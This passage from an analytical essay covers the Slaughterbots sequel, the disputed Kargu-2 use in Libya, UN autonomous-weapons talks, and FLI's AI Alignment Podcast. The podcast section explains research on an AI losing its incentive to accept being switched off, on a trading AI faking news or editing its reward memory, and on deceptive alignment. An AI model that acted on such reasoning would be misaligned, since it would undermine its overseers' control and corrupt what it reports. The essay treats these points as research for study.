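The two videos gave viewers detail that a montage can't, but they included little disagreement. Every participant Jones names either campaigned for binding rules or worked for an organisation that had proposed them. Including Scharre, or someone who shared his doubts, would have made the panel more useful.

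### Had such weapons already been used in battle?

In its press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI noted that some people had called the first film's scenario unrealistic, and said that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". It did not name the battlefield. Hambling wrote more cautiously that autonomous drones "may already have been used in Libya".

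The Libyan case rests on a few sentences in a 548-page report to the UN Security Council (2021) by experts investigating violations of the arms embargo on Libya. In a passage on how Turkish equipment helped the UN-backed government drive back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, the experts wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. They added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

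The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It can fly under manual control or autonomously (KPBS, 2021), so its presence in Libya doesn't show how anyone used it. The experts' wording doesn't show this either, because their "or" covers remotely piloted drones as well as Kargus, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The passage gives no place, date or death toll for any particular Kargu attack.

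Journalists noticed the passage in late May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, although the experts implied that they probably had. The next month, the Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also stressed that the experts had not said for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

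James Vincent of The Verge put the question to two specialists, in an article that Rešlová also reprints. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said, "we don't necessarily know if it was." He added that missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

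Vincent himself slightly overstated the evidence. He quoted the report as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the original the phrase refers to the loss of their Pantsir air-defence missile launchers.

The two specialists also disagreed more about what would count as proof than about Libya itself, because experts don't agree on where to draw the line between an autonomous weapon and a "loitering munition", which circles an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, from the 1980s, can wait for up to nine hours and then dive at an enemy radar without further orders. If the Harpy counts, autonomous weapons were in use decades before the first film, and nothing important changed after 2017. FLI defined them more narrowly, as weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention, and the Libyan evidence does not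 show that such a weapon was used.

FLI could fairly have claimed that such weapons might have been used in Libya. Russell's later statement that Kargus autonomously hunted down fighters there is also too strong. Jones's newsletter mentions another possible case, an Israeli drone swarm that found and attacked Hamas militants in Gaza in 2021, but doesn't specify whether a person approved the strikes. In August 2021, the ICRC, whose proposal FLI was promoting, said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. FLI didn't need the stronger claim, since a government can have good reason to ban a weapon that nobody has used yet.

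Kallenborn drew a different lesson from Libya, one that makes a ban look harder. Autonomy depends on programming, so a Kargu-2 that flies itself looks the same as one flown by a person. Scharre had made a similar point about tanks. If a panel of UN experts can't establish afterwards whether a drone chose its own target, treaty inspectors will have the same difficulty.

### Audience and press

The only dated audience figure comes from FLI's newsletter of December 21, 2021, in which Jones wrote that "over 10 million people" had watched the film on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. As with the first film, this is probably a count of plays rather than people. The figure may also be older than the newsletter, because Jones wrote in the same paragraph that the review conference was "next week", although the conference had opened on December 13.

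That uncertainty prevents a reliable comparison with the first film, which had passed 35 million views on all platforms after nine or ten weeks. If the sequel took three weeks to reach 10 million, the two films' weekly averages are about the same, but the sequel was probably behind the first film at the same point, since viral videos tend to get most of their views early. If it took ten days, it may have been ahead. FLI combined the sequel's YouTube views with those from the other two sites, so the figure also can't be compared with the first film's YouTube count.

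Besides Axios and Forbes, Jones lists coverage by Popular Mechanics and two BBC programmes. One of the programmes, *Click*, interviewed Russell and Javorsky and showed parts of both films. Russell was giving the BBC's Reith Lectures that month, including one on AI in warfare, which may partly explain the BBC's interest. Elon Musk responded to the film on Twitter with the word "Yikes."

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, told Hambling that he welcomed the attention but worried that both films made autonomous weapons look accurate, when the real ones were crude and unreliable. The drones in the sequel can tell adults from children and armed people from unarmed ones, so viewers might reasonably prefer them to drone strikes by human pilots today.

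FLI's own newsletter had evidence for his point. In it, Jones described a US Air Force targeting algorithm that people thought was right 90 percent of the time but was actually right about 25 percent of the time. Such inaccuracy supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable systems. The film mostly supports the proposed ban on targeting people, which would apply even to perfectly accurate weapons.

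### The treaty talks from 2021 to 2026

Campaigners were pessimistic when the review conference opened, according to The Next Web's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021). The CCW's expert group had met at the start of December without reaching consensus. The conference closed on December 17 with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed only that the expert group would meet for ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals.

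FLI hoped the film would influence the delegates, and Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, attended the conference. But nothing shows that the film changed any government's position. New Zealand announced at about the time of the release that it would push for a ban, and the Dutch government also changed its position that season. Governments usually take months to prepare such policies, so a film released within the same few weeks is unlikely to have caused either decision.

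FLI returned to the subject with *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, dated March 26, 2025 on its video page. UN talks came closer to a treaty in 2026. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the Seventh Review Conference in November, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that by 3:30 on the last morning the delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States preferred voluntary norms. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to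 make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while Tegmark called it "an empty agreement".

Support for a treaty is nevertheless broad. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. That is a looser test than support for a complete ban, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 30 countries that supported a ban in 2022. The growing use of drones in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa has also strengthened calls for a treaty, so it is hard to credit FLI's films with the increase. In the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states have supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop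 Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Løvold thinks that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could probably get a treaty that way, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless those countries joined.

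## Lucas Perry's AI Alignment Podcast and its place on the channel

Lucas Perry, who also worked on nuclear weapons risk at FLI, launched the AI Alignment Podcast in April 2018. It was for people willing to listen to a researcher for an hour or more, while FLI's films were for a mass audience. FLI counts 29 episodes up to 2020. It already had a monthly podcast, in which Ariel Conn talked to experts about AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, and the two shows ran at the same time.

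Perry explained his plans in the first episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). He wanted to interview researchers in technical and non-technical fields, from machine learning to ethics and psychology, and he treated the meaning of "value-aligned" as an open question. The Future of Life Institute's web pages for the interviews typically include a full transcript, a list of topics and links to papers. Perry would ask guests to explain an idea, then restate it in his own words, and occasionally they corrected him slightly. This method is good for beginners, though a guest interviewed alone rarely has to answer an opponent.

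Hadfield-Menell was a PhD student of Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and had worked on "The off-switch game". The paper gives a mathematical form to the idea about uncertain machines that Scott Alexander described at Asilomar. In its model, a robot always lets a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and believes that the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell called the rationality assumption "very, very strong" and said that even a little irrationality breaks the guarantee.

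For example, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. Letting her decide is worth 6 if she never makes a mistake, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad, and 5.5 if she chooses wrongly one time in twenty. Now suppose the robot has learned enough to be 99 percent sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 points, while letting the same fallible owner decide is worth 9.4, so the robot does better by its own estimate if it ignores her.

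Hadfield-Menell concluded that, in general, we should expect a system that keeps learning about people to lose its incentive to accept their control. The danger is greater if its designers left out some things people care about, because the system then becomes overconfident and disobeys more often than it should. He also thought a machine could be too obedient. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from whatever people tweeted at it, and users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised it.

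He returned in January 2019 for the eighth episode, which Perry recorded at Beneficial AGI 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute (2019).

### The overview with Rohin Shah

The most useful episode for a newcomer was probably the two-part overview of the field with Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Shah wrote a weekly newsletter summarising new alignment research, and had just given a survey talk in Puerto Rico that Perry told listeners to watch on the Future of Life Institute's channel. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* (2019) came out on April 11 and lasts 77 minutes. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019) followed two weeks later and lasts 67 minutes.

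Shah began with the research groups but soon switched to comparing approaches, since several groups worked on more than one. In the Future of Life Institute's transcript of Part 1, he warns that anything he says about other organisations is probably somewhat wrong, because he disagrees with how most people understand his own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the most unusual. Shah said MIRI believed that experiments on present systems can't give enough confidence about a machine far smarter than people, so researchers first need a theory of intelligence that allows something close to proof. MIRI was studying "embedded agency", the problem that a real AI is part of the world it acts on. Shah's example was an AI that trades shares to maximize the number in a bank account. Its designers assume it will read real news. If it works out that its actions can affect its own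 inputs, it could write fake articles that make its reward function register a fortune it hasn't made, or edit the number in its memory.

Part 2 goes further into this, including what an agent should do when its surroundings can predict it. Shah used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A nearly perfect predictor shows you two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. You can see the million, so taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000. Shah thought you should still take only the million, because it is there only because you are the kind of person who leaves the $1,000, though many philosophers would take both. His main conclusion was that MIRI was right that "we are confused about how intelligence works", according to the Future of Life Institute's transcript of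 Part 2.

Much of the work at CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind tried to get present-day systems to do what people want. Shah described the reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, as a bad user interface. Writing one implies that you know the best behaviour in every situation, which nobody does. Researchers were therefore trying easier ways for people to show what they want, such as demonstrating a task or picking the better of two attempts. Shah admitted that most of these techniques were unlikely to work for superintelligence, but their developers hoped that enough small advances would eventually add up to something that would.

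Other researchers at OpenAI wanted a complete plan for aligning a very capable AI. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to answer harder questions than they could alone, and the answers train the next assistant. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Shah explained that these researchers wanted AI to be corrigible, which he summarised as trying to help the person in charge. A corrigible AI might buy you apples when you wanted oranges, but only because it thought you wanted apples. This goal excited Shah most. He was less sure about the methods, which might need so much computing power that companies would use systems that needed less.

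Shah was also doubtful about limiting what an AI can do. One such method, which FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna was working on at DeepMind, penalises an AI for having a large impact on the world. Such limits are attractive because far more behaviours avoid catastrophe than achieve exactly what we want, so a safe one should be easier to find. But many of the things people want from AI have a large impact, and Shah expected economic pressure to push companies towards systems without the limits. He noted that Alex Turner, who was developing another such method, disagreed.

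Some research was meant to support all the other approaches. Robustness researchers try to make sure that an AI's rare failures aren't disasters. An AI that does what we want 99.9 percent of the time will still do something else 1,000 times in a million decisions. Interpretability researchers look inside a system to find out what it has learned. When researchers used one image classifier to generate pictures of a barbell, the pictures included muscular arms, because somebody had been lifting the barbell in its training pictures.

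The best part of the overview is Shah's account of his disagreement with Eric Drexler, who expected AI to develop as a collection of narrow services instead of one general agent. Shah thought single agents would eventually win because deep learning had already beaten systems built from separate modules in speech and image recognition. According to Shah, Drexler answered that this holds for narrow tasks, but that splitting up a sufficiently high-level task loses little. Shah replied that people divide work into parts because their brains are small, and AI won't have that limit. Drexler wasn't there to respond, but a listener can see what each side would have to show to be right.

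A year later, Perry invited Buck Shlegeris of MIRI to join Shah for the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), which runs for two hours and 21 minutes. Shah criticised a traditional argument that advanced AI will be dangerous because it will maximise some goal. He said that any behaviour maximises some goal. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a goal that rewards each twitch, so the mathematics alone is no reason to expect danger. Shlegeris objected that Shah was unfairly making the early arguments sound wrong, and Shah then agreed that their spirit was correct. Shah probably would not have conceded this in response to Perry's restatements.

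The interviews also show how quickly the subject changed. In Part 2 of the 2019 overview, Perry asked what work there had been on "inner optimisers", parts of an AI that pursue goals of their own. Shah answered, "Clarifying that they could exist," and wasn't sure there had been much else. By the time of the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), Shah had spent much of the year on the related problem of inner alignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. He described an AI trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still dodged every obstacle and ran to the right.

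### Ethics

According to the Future of Life Institute, three consecutive episodes in 2018 were about moral philosophy. Brian Tomasik and David Pearce discussed metaethics, William MacAskill discussed moral uncertainty, and Peter Singer discussed whether there are moral facts. In *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter*, Kumar (2019) picked out three guests from the first year, Singer, MacAskill and Pearce.

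MacAskill's episode was about how alignment work can make progress despite moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is right. An engineer who builds one theory into a powerful AI may have chosen the wrong one, and the mistake might be irreversible. Giving several theories some weight seems safer, but there is no obvious way to weigh, for example, a broken promise against a certain amount of happiness.

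Metaethics is the study of whether moral claims can be true and, if so, what makes them true. If there are moral facts, a sufficiently capable AI might discover some that people have missed. If there are none, it can only learn what people value, or would value after more thought. The question has practical consequences because someone who expects an AI to discover moral facts may be more willing to let it overrule people.

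Shah and Shlegeris came back to this in 2020. They thought an AI could become very good at predicting what people would say is right, which is a question of fact. To get from those predictions to what the AI ought to do, its designers have to add an assumption, such as that it ought to do whatever people say is right. Shah thought that might be a very reasonable assumption, but no amount of data about people would prove it.

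People also disagree with each other, which Perry and Meia Chita-Tegmark discussed as guests on Conn's podcast, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics And The Value Alignment Problem*. Technical researchers had barely begun to work on that problem. Hadfield-Menell said he was still trying to understand the case of one robot and one person. Even with two people, such as a system's designer and its user, somebody has to decide whom the robot should obey. The philosophy episodes were therefore more relevant to alignment than they might seem, because they dealt with questions that the engineers had mostly postponed.

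### On YouTube, and then on camera

Perry clearly put the series on YouTube. The show notes for the first episode and both parts of the 2019 overview list YouTube first among the places to subscribe, as do the Future of Life Institute's notes for April 2020. But YouTube was probably a secondary outlet. FLI's newsletters from the end of 2018 and October and December 2019 list SoundCloud, iTunes, Google Play and Stitcher as places to find the podcasts, but not YouTube.

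FLI doesn't say whether those early uploads were filmed, but they were probably audio over a still image. In 2019, Perry asked people to subscribe on their "preferred listening platform", and the pages for the overview don't offer a separate video. The page for Shah's November 2, 2021 interview links to a "video version", so FLI was filming at least some interviews by then. It may have started earlier.

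By that time the series had become part of the main FLI podcast. Conn was leaving her role in autumn 2019 and handed her show to Perry, as Kumar (2019) announced in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*. Perry hosted both podcasts for a while and still used the AI Alignment Podcast name in April 2020. Outsiders didn't always distinguish the two. CHAI's *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* (2020) listed the episode with Shah and Shlegeris under the "Future of Life Podcast", next to Russell's conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Perry introduced the 2021 interview simply as an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Gus Docker is now the podcast's host and director, according to the Future of Life Institute.

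### Listeners and their responses

The podcasts had a small audience that grew quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Perry and Conn produced 20 episodes in 2018, and the podcasts received 83,000 listens, nearly triple the 2017 figure. That is about 4,000 per episode if all the listens were to that year's episodes. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reported about 300,000 listens in 2020, up 23 percent, which implies roughly 244,000 in 2019.

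None of these figures is for YouTube or for the AI Alignment Podcast alone. The apparent jump in 2019 may also be partly due to *Not Cool*, Conn's 27-episode series on climate change, if FLI included it. The 2020 total includes interviews with Yuval Noah Harari and Sam Harris, who probably attracted many people with no particular interest in alignment.

Kumar (2020) reported in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* that the most popular alignment episodes of 2019 were "On Consciousness, Qualia, & Meaning" and the first part of Shah's overview. Listeners evidently wanted both the philosophy and the technical material, though Kumar gives no numbers for either episode.

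Forum discussions are better evidence of what people learned from Perry's interviews than the listener quotations on FLI's podcast page, which call the interviews excellent but were chosen by FLI. In the EA Forum comments on *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment*, a listener who had found the episode "particularly informative" summarised the problem and asked for corrections. Someone, probably Hubinger, replied that the listener had described only deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to have the right goal. Inner alignment is broader and includes systems that pursue the wrong goal without pretending. The respondent added that there were no good real examples of deceptive alignment at the time.

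The 2020 overview drew responses from some of the researchers whose work it covered. FLI's transcript also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. One researcher who worked on limiting AI's impact agreed with the guests that the method might never be usable on a very advanced system, but thought it was still worth studying because it helped him understand why machines seek power. Krakovna found a mistake in Shah's claim that an agent with perfect beliefs never gains or loses power. Shah corrected himself in writing, since even such an agent can lose options by doing something irreversible.
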